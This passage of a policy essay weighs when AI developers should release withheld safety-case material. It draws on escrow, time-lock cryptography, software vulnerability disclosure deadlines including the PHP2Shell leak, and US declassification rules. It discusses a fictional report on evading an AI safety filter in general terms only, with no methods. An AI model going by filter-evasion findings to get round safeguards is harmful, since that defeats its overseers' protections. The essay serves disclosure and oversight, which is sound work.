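Escrow protects against the developer losing the text or refusing to release it. The developer gives the text and the salt to a third party, with written instructions about when to publish them. The third party can check them against the public hash on the day they arrive, so the developer can't pass off a blank page or a revised draft as the original.

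The drawback is that thieves could steal the text from the holder too, and the holder might give in to pressure or go out of business. The developer can reduce these risks by encrypting the text, giving a copy to each of five institutions, and splitting the key among them so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979. It would then take three holders conspiring to leak the text early, or three refusing or disappearing to block its release.

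Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed a way to do without the holders in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). The developer encrypts the text and publishes it with a puzzle whose solution unlocks the key. To make the puzzle, it multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, then chooses a starting number a and a number of steps t. The solution is

b = a^(2^t) mod n

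where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known way to find b is to square a, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The developer knows the primes and can take a shortcut. It reduces 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), then raises a to that much smaller power. It can therefore make a puzzle in moments that takes everyone else years. At ten million squarings a second, a five-year lock needs about 1.6 × 10^15 of them.

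Choosing t is hard because it means predicting how fast future computers will be. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, designed to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialised hardware was about to finish it after roughly two months. A time lock therefore opens first for whoever has the fastest hardware, which for Item B could be a well-funded attacker.

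Newer schemes instead use a public beacon such as drand, a network of independent organisations that jointly publish a new digital signature every few seconds. With tlock, a scheme from 2023, a developer can encrypt a text so that the key is the signature due at a chosen future time. Once that signature is published, anyone can decrypt the text without running a computer for years. The developer has to trust that the network will still exist then, and that not enough of its members will collude to produce the signature early.

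With either kind of lock, once the encrypted file is public, nobody can stop the release. Suppose the developer locks Item A for a year because it expects to replace the filter in six months, but the new filter has the same weakness. Item A still becomes readable on schedule, and attackers can use it. If Anthropic had put a 90-day time lock on its flaw reports, the serious ones that are now overdue would have become public automatically, whether or not a patch existed. The developer could keep the encrypted file private so that it can still cancel the release, but then outsiders would again have to trust it to release the material.

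Escrow suits Items A and B better, because the escrow holder can postpone publication if the old methods still work or the biology is still dangerous. A time lock is reasonable only for Item C, which would give an attacker almost nothing. Even for Item C, the developer should leave out the names of the staff who raised doubts. With a separate hash for each name, the developer could still prove later who those staff were, if they agreed.

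## Short deadlines in software vulnerability disclosure

Hashes and escrow can protect a withheld text until its release date, but someone still has to choose the date. Security researchers have set dates for publishing software flaws for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy, called an embargo, is usually limited to between two weeks and about four months. That is far shorter than the five years that California requires AI developers to keep redacted text.

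### One flaw under Google's policy

Google Project Zero (2019) has the best-known deadline. Project Zero is a team of Google researchers who look for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Suppose the team finds a flaw in the software that runs a phone's graphics chip and reports it to the chipmaker on March 1.

The chipmaker has 90 days to release a fix. If it does so in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days for people to install the fix and then publishes the technical details. If the chipmaker misses the deadline, Project Zero normally publishes on day 90. The chipmaker can get up to 14 extra days if it commits to releasing the fix within them, but Project Zero subtracts those days from the 30 for installation.

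| What the chipmaker does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on April 30 | May 30 |
| Releases a fix on May 25 | June 24 |
| Gets an extension and releases a fix on June 10 | June 29 at the latest |
| Has no fix by May 30 and can't promise one within two weeks | May 30 |
| Refuses to fix the flaw | After the refusal, without waiting for the deadline |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the chipmaker gets seven days instead of 90.

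The wait after a fix is short because attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Project Zero has found that they quickly learn the full details even when the vendor withholds them, whereas defenders rarely have the resources for the same analysis. Defenders can use the published details to test whether the fix works and decide how urgently to install it.

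Publishing an unfixed flaw is harder to defend. Project Zero argues that doing so makes little difference to attackers in the short term, because a typical report covers only one of several flaws that an attack would need. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way to break in.

### Announcing that a secret exists

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of each report. In the example, the notice would appear around March 8. It would give the chipmaker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

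Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, introduced the notices as a trial because fixes were slow to pass from one company to another. A chipmaker might have a fix ready for weeks before the phone makers that use its chips add it to their own updates. A notice tells the phone makers that there is something to ask about. Willis described it as an alert that would not give attackers a blueprint.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. One of his readers replied that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

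AI developers could attach the same kind of notice to a redaction. The missing appendix in Anthropic's February risk report has no title or date. A notice would give its subject, the day Anthropic withheld it and the day it will be released, without revealing its contents.

The expiry date is the more useful part of the notice. Anthropic already promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Adding a date would set a deadline for release, so a journalist or regulator could list every late item without seeing the withheld material.

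Schneier's point about severity also applies to a notice such as "Report on filter evasion, due in June", which could describe a weakness that took experts months to find or one that took an hour. The developer could publish the time-to-evade curve with the notice, unless the curve showed that the filter was easy to evade.

### Other deadlines

Other organisations use different periods. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes flaws 45 days after it first contacts the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, gives vendors 120 days. Linux distributors, who package the operating system for users, share private mailing lists with a maximum embargo of 14 days.

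| Who sets the limit | Usual limit | Work to finish in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux distributors' lists | 14 days | Packaging a fix for each distribution |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Writing a fix, often across several vendors |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | Writing a fix, then installing it |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 90 days, plus 45 after a fix | Writing a fix, then installing it |
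| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Writing a fix |

Deadlines vary partly because the amount of work left to do varies. Distributors often learn of a flaw when its fix is nearly ready, so two weeks can be enough. But CERT/CC allows 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120 for much the same job, because they judge differently how hard to push vendors.

In 2022 the Zero Day Initiative also introduced shorter deadlines than usual, of 30 to 90 days depending on severity, for flaws that a vendor had tried and failed to fix. A similar rule would suit AI filters, which developers may have to repair more than once.

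### Evidence that deadlines speed up repairs

Google's researchers worked without fixed disclosure deadlines for more than a decade before Project Zero. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took over six months and some vendors never fixed the flaws. Once deadlines were in place, one vendor responded 40% faster, in a comparison of bugs in the same product over seven years. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

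By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a fix. It therefore reports that vendors fixed 95.5% on time. The figures since February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, are more revealing:

| Outcome since February 2015 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
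| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

On day 90, vendors still hadn't fixed 298 flaws. They fixed 80% of those in the next two weeks. At their average pace over the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about a quarter, and the remaining flaws were presumably harder to fix. Vendors seem to have been working towards the deadline.

Most of the apparent improvement came from the two-week extension, not from vendors meeting the 90-day deadline more often. Before the extension existed, Project Zero published 35 of 204 flaws (17%) without a fix. Since then, vendors have missed the 90-day deadline for about 15% of flaws.

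Google collected these numbers about its own policy, without a comparison group of similar flaws that had no deadline. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other repairs, and that part would disappear if every report had a deadline.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), an independent study by Ashish Arora and three co-authors, offers similar evidence. It combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a flaw affected the time vendors took to release a patch. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. The study was observational, so other differences between the flaws could explain part of the result.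 It also measured the effect of actual publication, whereas most of Project Zero's deadlines work through the threat of publication.

Project Zero is an outsider with a firm policy, but in rare cases it has decided that publishing on time would do more harm than waiting. It lists ten extensions beyond the normal rules, the longest of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. Four of the ten were for flaws that attackers were already using, and three of those had waits of around 100 days instead of seven.

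### Whether AI has made 90 days too long

A 90-day embargo is only useful if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Before AI tools became good at finding flaws, that risk looked fairly low. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Another team, including Schneier, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. If discoveries are spread evenly over the year, those estimates imply a 1% to 5% chance during any 90 days.

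In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (April 2026) questioned whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. He coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, which AI-assisted researchers were flooding with submissions. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so that one researcher's discovery might later appear in a model's answers to another user.

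Greg Dahlman (2026), replying in the same thread, thought the training risk was overstated, since training a major model takes much longer than 14 days. He added that attackers are likely to soon find a flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find may stay secret for longer.

Stanley's main objection was that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that dropping the embargo would turn every report into an emergency for the same few maintainers. He agreed with another participant that people who publish a flaw should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch.

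By May some critics were calling the 90-day policy dead. OODA Loop's *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* quotes a security researcher who wanted vendors to patch every critical flaw immediately, because language models had cut the time to find and exploit flaws to almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports an expert's warning that AI could turn a patch into an attack in 30 minutes. If that speed is typical, keeping the details secret for 30 days after a fix protects very few people.

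Software maintainers' workload has become heavy. The security team for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, published 15 flaws between July and October 2026 and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A shorter deadline wouldn't have given the team more people to read the reports.

Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, shared an article that called for faster repairs, large-scale coordinated patching and investment in automated repair. This seems the most sensible response, because it would help vendors work faster before their deadlines are shortened. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has pushed for faster installation with a three-day deadline for patching. In Information Security Buzz, Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State agreed that the matter was urgent but thought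 three days was too short for many organisations.

Anthropic's 30-day extension for overdue flaws, in November, went in the other direction.

### The PHP embargo that leaked

In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server. The embargoed details leaked just before the fix was due.

PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one of the project's developers saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, before the embargo. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

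On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on August 24. These discoveries suggest that older estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered are now too low. However, Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so the first two finders were looking in the same place at the same time. The foundation made the fix its top priority and had it ready 71 days later. Under CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, the details would have been published in late September, before a fix was available.

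According to Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, nearly 100 vendors were working to the release date. The secret came apart in the last week:

- **October 16:** One of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw that night with an AI model and a basic prompt.
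- **October 17:** Attackers made the first attempts to use the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **October 20:** A forum user posted the flaws' reference numbers and the planned release date.
- **October 21, 07:41 UTC:** Chainguard released software containing the fix.
- **October 21, 14:00 UTC:** The PHP project was due to release the fix to everyone, a day earlier than originally planned.

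The forum user told Tom's Hardware that they hadn't known about the restrictions (*Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif also published a demonstration video by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack.

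Accidents like these become likely when so many people know a secret. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 63%. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, partly for this reason. But the PHP project needed hosting companies and distributors to have the fix ready, so it couldn't have kept the group very small.

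Chainguard released its fix early on purpose. Lorenc said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much of the information was already public, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release once attacks begin. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that vendors had seen only people probing for a way in, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. The foundation also objected that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while most PHP users were still waiting for theirs.

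Barnes sided with the foundation, because someone is always probing and an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last. Later evidence gives Lorenc somewhat more support. Whittaker (2026) notes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that Amazon found some exploitation before the embargo ended. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the PHP project had itself reserved the right to publish early if there was "evidence of active exploitation". Neither side had decided beforehand what would count as evidence.

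The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and probably prevented many attacks, but he also credits luck because the flaws were hard to exploit. There were still victims, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes one attack to a group with suspected links to China.

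The leak was manageable mainly because it came late. The fix was almost ready, so the PHP project could respond by publishing it a day early. If the leak had come in August, the project would have had no fix to publish. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that part of the October fix was incomplete and that the project had to repair it in November.

The Chainguard episode also weakens the argument that notices are harmless. Project Zero reasoned that merely announcing that a product has a flaw doesn't help an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. If Lorenc's account is right, a hint that a PHP vulnerability was coming was enough for a skilled team with an AI model to find it within hours. A notice for a withheld safety document should therefore state the type of document and its expiry date without indicating which part of the safeguard failed.

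### How far the comparison with safety cases holds

A software embargo can end safely because a patch removes the flaw, at least for people who install it. An AI developer often can't remove a weakness completely. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards work by making evasion take longer, and a new filter might add 40 days of effort or only two. Old evasion methods might also work again after small changes. The developer would have to decide how much better the new filter must be to count as a fix.

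Fixes can reach users of hosted AI models faster than they reached PHP users. The PHP project patched only version 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the filter for all its users at once, so it doesn't need Project Zero's 30 days for installation. This doesn't work if people can download the model, because the developer can't update their copies.

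The bigger difference is who controls the deadline. Project Zero writes its own reports and can publish them without the vendor's permission, so a vendor that does nothing still faces publication on day 90. An AI developer usually commissions the tests, keeps the results and chooses the release date, so it can set a new date if it misses the first. The PHP team was in a similar position in 2024. It had noticed a problem itself, no outsider was waiting to publish it, and work moved slowly for months. A demonstrated attack, which also came from outside the team, probably did more than a deadline to change that.

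A threat to publish would also be less credible against an AI developer than against a software vendor. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, it embarrasses the vendor and, if the team is right about attackers, puts users in little extra danger. Publishing a working method for getting weapons advice from a model could endanger people who have never used the model. The method might also be usable without further work, unlike a flaw that is only one part of an attack. The developer would know that an outsider with a copy would hesitate to publish it.

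Software flaws also have an unofficial deadline, because someone else may find them. This limits how long a vendor can benefit from silence. The same limit applies to filter evasion, but not to a company's internal reasoning, because outsiders can't independently rediscover what a memo says.

### Deadlines for Items A, B and C

Item A, the report on evading the filter, most resembles a software flaw. Within a week of receiving the report, the fictional developer could publish a notice with an expiry date 90 days away, and replace the filter before then. It could then publish the report as soon as testers confirmed that the old evasion methods no longer worked.

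If the developer had no working replacement by day 90, it could release the general findings and mark the item as overdue, much as Project Zero labels reports with a missed deadline. It shouldn't publish everything, as Project Zero does, because the methods would give attackers instructions. The public would still know that the developer was running a filter with a known weakness, which would keep some of the pressure on the developer. To prevent an argument like the one between Chainguard and PHP, the notice should also state what evidence of attacks would justify an earlier release.

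A 90-day deadline wouldn't help with Item B, the biology questions and answers. No vendor could issue a patch, so the deadline wouldn't speed up any repair, and publication on day 91 would be as dangerous as on day one. The developer could still use the notice to state that the questions exist and to give a date by which it must release them or explain again why it can't.

Item C, the approval memo, contains nothing to repair either, but most of it would be safe to publish at any time. Software disclosure deadlines allow time for writing and installing patches, so they offer little guidance on whether 90 days would be right for the memo. The developer would have to weigh commercial secrets and the privacy of staff who raised doubts against the public's interest in seeing the reasons for approval while the model is still in use.

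## Multi-year schedules in government declassification

Governments keep many documents secret that contain no flaw to fix, such as intelligence reports and records of old decisions, and they usually set release dates years ahead. Declassification officially ends that secrecy on a set date, after a specified event or following a review. In the United States, most declassification follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

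The order is still in force. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an August post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), cites it as the source of the current rules. ISOO is part of the National Archives and monitors official secrecy. White House staff began work on an overhaul in June 2022, but according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the 2024 talks ended without a new policy.

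### One report's path to release

Suppose an army official writes a report on March 1, 2026, about a weakness in a military radio network. The official may classify the report only if they can describe how its release would damage national security. They mark it with their name or position, the reason for classifying it, which paragraphs are classified, and when the classification ends.

The official first looks for a date or event that matches how long the information will stay sensitive. If the army plans to replace the radios in 2029, the mark could read "declassify when the last radio leaves service", and secrecy would end automatically on that day. If the official can't name an earlier date, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if ten seems too short. Only information that would identify a human intelligence source and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from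 these limits.

Old files often have missing or vague marks, so the order adds a backstop date, the latest date by which the government must release an item or justify its secrecy again. For records of permanent historical value, secrecy ends on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency can exempt specific information if its release would clearly do one of the following:

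- reveal an intelligence source or weaken a method of spying
- help someone develop, make or use weapons of mass destruction
- weaken American codes or codebreaking
- weaken the use of advanced technology in a weapon
- reveal war plans that are still active
- seriously harm foreign relations
- make it harder to protect the president and other officials
- reveal current vulnerabilities or seriously weaken emergency plans
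- break a law or treaty that forbids release

The radio report would qualify only if the weakness still existed in 2051. The army would have to apply at least a year ahead, explain why the information must stay secret, and propose a new date or "a specific and independently verifiable event". A panel of officials from several agencies could refuse. Each further extension is harder to get:

| Limit | Date for the radio report | What it takes to go beyond it |
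|---|---|---|
| Event chosen by the official | 2029, if the army keeps to its plan | A new decision that meets the same standards |
| Ten years | March 1, 2036 | A judgement that the report will stay sensitive for longer |
| Automatic declassification | December 31, 2051 | One of the nine exemptions |
| 50 years | December 31, 2076 | A human source, a key weapons design concept or an extraordinary case |
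| 75 years | December 31, 2101 | Formal approval by the panel |

Filing can also delay release. If the army keeps the report in a single block with papers dated as late as 2031, the 25 years start from the newest paper, and the report is not released until the end of 2056. Agencies can take up to five extra years for tapes and other media that are hard to review, and up to three for records they overlooked.

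If the report doesn't have permanent historical value, it may never be released. The order lets such records stay classified until the agency destroys them, and the National Archives says only 1% to 3% of federal records are permanent.

Most secret documents take their release date from earlier documents. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* counted 58,501 original decisions to classify information that year, against an estimated 49 million reuses of already classified information. A new document takes the latest date among its sources, so one sentence from a 25-year report can keep a summary secret for longer than the rest of its contents require. The secrecy period for copied information still runs from when it was first classified.

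### Nuclear weapons information has no release date

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses the term Restricted Data for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official deciding to classify it, and it stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would not pose an undue risk. That decision depends partly on how widely known the information already is.

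A second category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mostly covers military matters such as the size and location of old stockpiles, and the Energy and Defense departments have to agree before releasing it.

The executive order can't override the Act, so the 25-year clock doesn't apply to either category. Some details of the bombs built in 1945 are still secret, on the reasoning that a bomb design still works after 25 years. The Act calls for continuous review, but its weakness is that it sets no date by which officials must reconsider a particular secret, so nobody has to explain why a harmless detail is still classified.

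Item A, the report on evading the filter, is the one of the fictional developer's three documents that most resembles the radio report. It describes a weakness that should disappear when the developer replaces the filter. The exemption for vulnerabilities covers only current ones, and the same limit should apply to Item A.

Item B, the biology questions and answers, is closest to Restricted Data because it also stays dangerous as it ages. The order treats information about biological weapons much like information about nuclear weapons, exempting key design concepts from its usual limits.

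A government version of Item C, the approval memo, might not qualify for classification. The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide an administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Presidential Records Act is a closer match. It lets a president keep confidential advice from aides closed to the public for up to 12 years after leaving office. This protects frank discussion without requiring anyone to claim that the discussion is dangerous.

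### Why automatic release still needs reviewers

Before 1995, a secret document generally stayed secret until somebody found time to review it. That year, President Clinton ordered that documents be declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency acted to keep them secret. The rule doesn't require agencies to review files before they are declassified, but an agency that is afraid of releasing something dangerous still reviews them before the deadline.

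More than one agency often has to review a file. If the radio report mentions a CIA source, the army has to identify the passage so that the CIA can review it. The National Declassification Center, which the 2009 order created within the National Archives, coordinates these referrals. An agency that doesn't respond within a year loses its claim to secrecy, but a single file can contain claims from several agencies.

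Congress added another check in 1998 because it was concerned that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets as they rushed to open old files. The Kyl-Lott amendment requires reviewers to search records page by page for nuclear weapons information unless the records are highly unlikely to contain any. In 1999, Congress extended the search to files that agencies had already opened.

The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, reported in 2006 that the Department of Energy had surveyed more than 200 million released pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about one in 30,000. The search had cost $22 million, about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as the numbers and locations of Cold War weapons, and probably posed little danger. But a single page of usable design information could be a serious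 danger, and reviewers could find it only by searching.

Reviewers also withhold more than they need to. Many agencies use pass-fail review, in which one secret sentence can keep a whole document closed. ISOO's 2017 report urged agencies to redact such sentences and release the rest where they had the technology and staff.

### The records that went back into the vault

In December 2005, Matthew Aid, an intelligence historian, noticed that documents he had copied years earlier at the National Archives were no longer on the open shelves. Agencies had been quietly removing them since the 1990s. One was a CIA assessment from October 1950 that China probably wouldn't enter the Korean War that year, though Chinese troops crossed into Korea in force that same month. The New York Times and the National Security Archive made the removals public in February 2006.

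The agencies argued that many of these records had never been properly declassified, because whoever released them hadn't consulted every agency whose secrets they contained. ISOO audited the withdrawals, and the Archivist of the United States announced the results on April 26, 2006. The auditors counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records. In a sample of 1,353, they judged that 24% clearly didn't qualify for classification and another 12% were questionable. They also found that the CIA had withdrawn some entirely unclassified records to disguise which records it cared about.

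The agencies could therefore justify withdrawing about two-thirds of the sampled records. Even so, withdrawing a record that researchers had already copied could do little to protect its contents, and it drew attention to them. The 2009 order makes such withdrawals harder. An agency head must now personally approve each one in writing and show that it would prevent significant damage and that the government can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. ISOO's director must also agree if the public has been able to use the record at the National Archives.

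### How well the schedule works

The government has repeatedly struggled to meet its own declassification deadlines. Clinton's order gave agencies until 2000 to deal with their oldest files, and later orders moved the deadline to 2001, then 2003 for some records, then the end of 2006. ISOO (2005) estimated that agencies had reviewed 44 million pages in fiscal year 2004 and had 155 million left to review. At that pace, they would have finished only about 100 million of those by the end of 2006. David (2013) records that the 2003 replacement order kept three grounds for delay and added four new ones. The 2009 order kept the original three and modified the others.

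Another backlog built up at the National Archives, where records transferred from agencies waited to be processed. The center created by the 2009 order had until the end of 2013 to clear it. *New From NARA* (Price, 2013) reproduced a progress report from that summer, when the center had assessed all 357 million pages and completed quality checks on referrals for 278 million, but had finished processing only 118 million. The center could accurately describe the backlog as fully assessed or as one-third finished.

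ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023) gives detailed figures for fiscal year 2022, in millions of pages:

| Type of review | Released in full | Released in part | Withheld | No final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, at 25 years | 78.2 | 1.5 | 128.8 | 229.4 |
| Systematic, a later look at exempted records | 0.7 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 5.8 |
| Mandatory, when someone requests a record | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Not given |

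Agencies fully released only 18% of the pages in the automatic programme. They made no decision on more than half, presumably in many cases because another agency still had to review them. Of the pages they decided on, they released 38% at least in part.

Reviewers released a much higher share of the pages that people requested, 87% in full or in part. People probably request records they expect to get, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the frequency of partial release suggests that pass-fail review keeps a lot of harmless text secret.

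The equivalent of 389 full-time staff worked on automatic declassification that year. If they worked 2,000 hours each, they had about 13 seconds for each page they released or withheld. Nobody can read a page carefully in that time, so they must have decided on many files in bulk. ISOO's departing director, Mark Bradley, recommended ending the automatic system. He thought it couldn't keep up with paper records, let alone digital ones, and that most of these records would probably never be released.

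The number of pages released each year has hardly grown in two decades. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal year 2000 counted 74.6 million pages released through automatic and systematic review, and agencies released 78.8 million in full in 2022. The number varied in between. In 2017, agencies reviewed 83.8 million pages in the automatic programme and released about 46 million, or 55%.

The trend is hard to follow because ISOO has changed what it publishes. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) notes that the 2018 report was 12 pages long, down from 69, and omitted page counts and costs. The data chapter of the 2024 report covers staff and spending but not pages reviewed. It reports 1,384 total declassification staff, down from 2,058 two years earlier, although the number working on automatic review barely changed.

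The cost is even less clear. ISOO estimated that the government spent $18.39 billion on classification in 2017, but most of that went to guarding secrets by vetting staff, securing buildings and protecting computers. Later figures are too erratic to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, just under $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) called the estimating process "useless", because agencies were probably counting differently each year.

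Declassified records don't always reach the public promptly. The National Declassification Center's *NDC Release Lists* (2026), updated in October, announced 107 groups of records that had completed the declassification process since April, including Top Secret army logistics files from 1954. The center warned that some might still need review for other sensitive information, such as personal details. Blanton (2023), the National Security Archive's director, told a Senate committee that the State Department's official history of foreign relations now appears after about 40 years, though the law sets a limit of 30. He blamed slow reviews by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

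Records created in 2001 reach their 25-year deadline on December 31, 2026, which puts files on the September 11 attacks among the next to come due. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, asks in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) for priority release of 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings from the commission that investigated the attacks. The board notes that the commission had wanted these records to be public. They are short enough to read in a few days, so a shortage of reviewers can't be the only reason the government still hadn't fully opened them more than two decades later.

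AI may eventually speed up the reading. The board saw demonstrations of CIA tools in 2025, and a research laboratory was testing machine learning on real records. The National Archives is at an earlier stage. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* schedules market research on AI review tools for 2026 and their first use on federal records for 2028. The agency is still developing a way to measure access to formerly restricted records. Once it has a baseline, it aims to increase its reviews by 1%.

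### Britain's shorter clock

Britain has shown that a government can shorten its schedule. Departments used to send historical records to the National Archives, where the public can read them, after 30 years. An independent review in 2009 recommended 15 years, and in 2010 Parliament chose 20.

Cutting the wait by ten years created a temporary surge of work, because departments had to process two years' worth of records every year for a decade from 2013. They can still keep sensitive files for longer with a minister's approval. An AI developer that adopted release dates late would face a similar surge, because it would have to go back and date all its old redactions as well as the new ones.

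### What an AI developer could copy

The rule about marking documents would need little change for safety cases. On the day a developer withholds a passage, a named employee would record the reason and a release date or event, with a default date if nobody can decide. Anyone who reused the passage in a later report would copy the date as well. Otherwise, a company like Anthropic, which publishes a risk report every three to six months, could restart the waiting period with each new report.

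Setting a date in advance seems workable for many government secrets. In 2017 officials set a term of ten years or less in 66% of their original classification decisions, up from 30% the year before. But officials don't always follow the requirement to specify when secrecy ends. In fiscal year 2023 ISOO examined 38 of the guides that tell staff how to classify information, and 18% didn't properly specify a release date or event. The next year it found the same fault in one guide out of nine.

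An event that triggers release should be worded so that outsiders can check whether it has happened. An outside tester could confirm that "the old evasion methods no longer work", but only the developer would know whether it had met a condition such as "when we retire this filter". The developer should also set a backstop date in case the event never happens.

The government's periods are much too long for AI. At Anthropic's current pace, 25 years would cover 50 to 100 risk reports. California requires developers to keep redacted text for only five years, so a developer that adopted even the ten-year limit could legally delete a passage halfway through the wait. The government's sequence is more useful than its numbers. It starts with a short default, allows a longer ceiling, and requires a stronger justification for each extension. A developer might use one year, then three, then yearly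 renewals with published reasons, and keep the text until its release.

Private companies also lack the institutions that make a long schedule possible. Federal agencies have a legal duty to preserve permanent records and eventually transfer them to the National Archives. If an agency is abolished without a successor, the agency that holds its files can declassify them. No equivalent body can release a bankrupt AI company's withheld material, and no counterpart to ISOO inspects the redactions of companies still in business. Escrow could replace the archive, but the developer would have to arrange it before running into financial trouble.

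A developer would have far less material to review than a government with hundreds of millions of pages. If a safety case had 500 withheld pages and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the review would take about 42 hours. Red-team transcripts could add a lot more, but page-by-page review would still be far more manageable than it is for a government, so a developer could hardly blame a backlog for missing its release dates.

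An AI developer would find it harder to reverse a mistaken release, however. The agencies that took records off the open shelves were dealing mainly with paper in one building, and even then researchers still had copies. A developer that published dangerous material online would have almost no chance of recovering it.

Under a schedule of this kind, the developer would release Item A once outside testers confirm that the old methods fail against the new filter. If they haven't confirmed this by the 90-day date on the item's notice, the developer would have to either publish the report or explain the delay. Item B would have no automatic release date, because a mistaken release couldn't be undone. The developer would have to justify withholding it again each year, which the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require for nuclear secrets.

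Item C would have a fixed release date, which the developer couldn't extend to avoid embarrassment. If the developer approved deployment in January 2027 and used the three-year maximum, it would publish the memo by January 2030, without the names of the staff who raised doubts. By then the competitor's launch date would have lost its commercial value.

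## Release after a safeguard has been changed

The fictional developer has promised to publish Item A, its report on evading the filter, once it changes the filter. It could technically keep that promise by adjusting one setting, or by installing a better filter in its main product while leaving the weak one on an older model. A safeguard trigger therefore needs a precise definition of "changed".

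### What counts as a change

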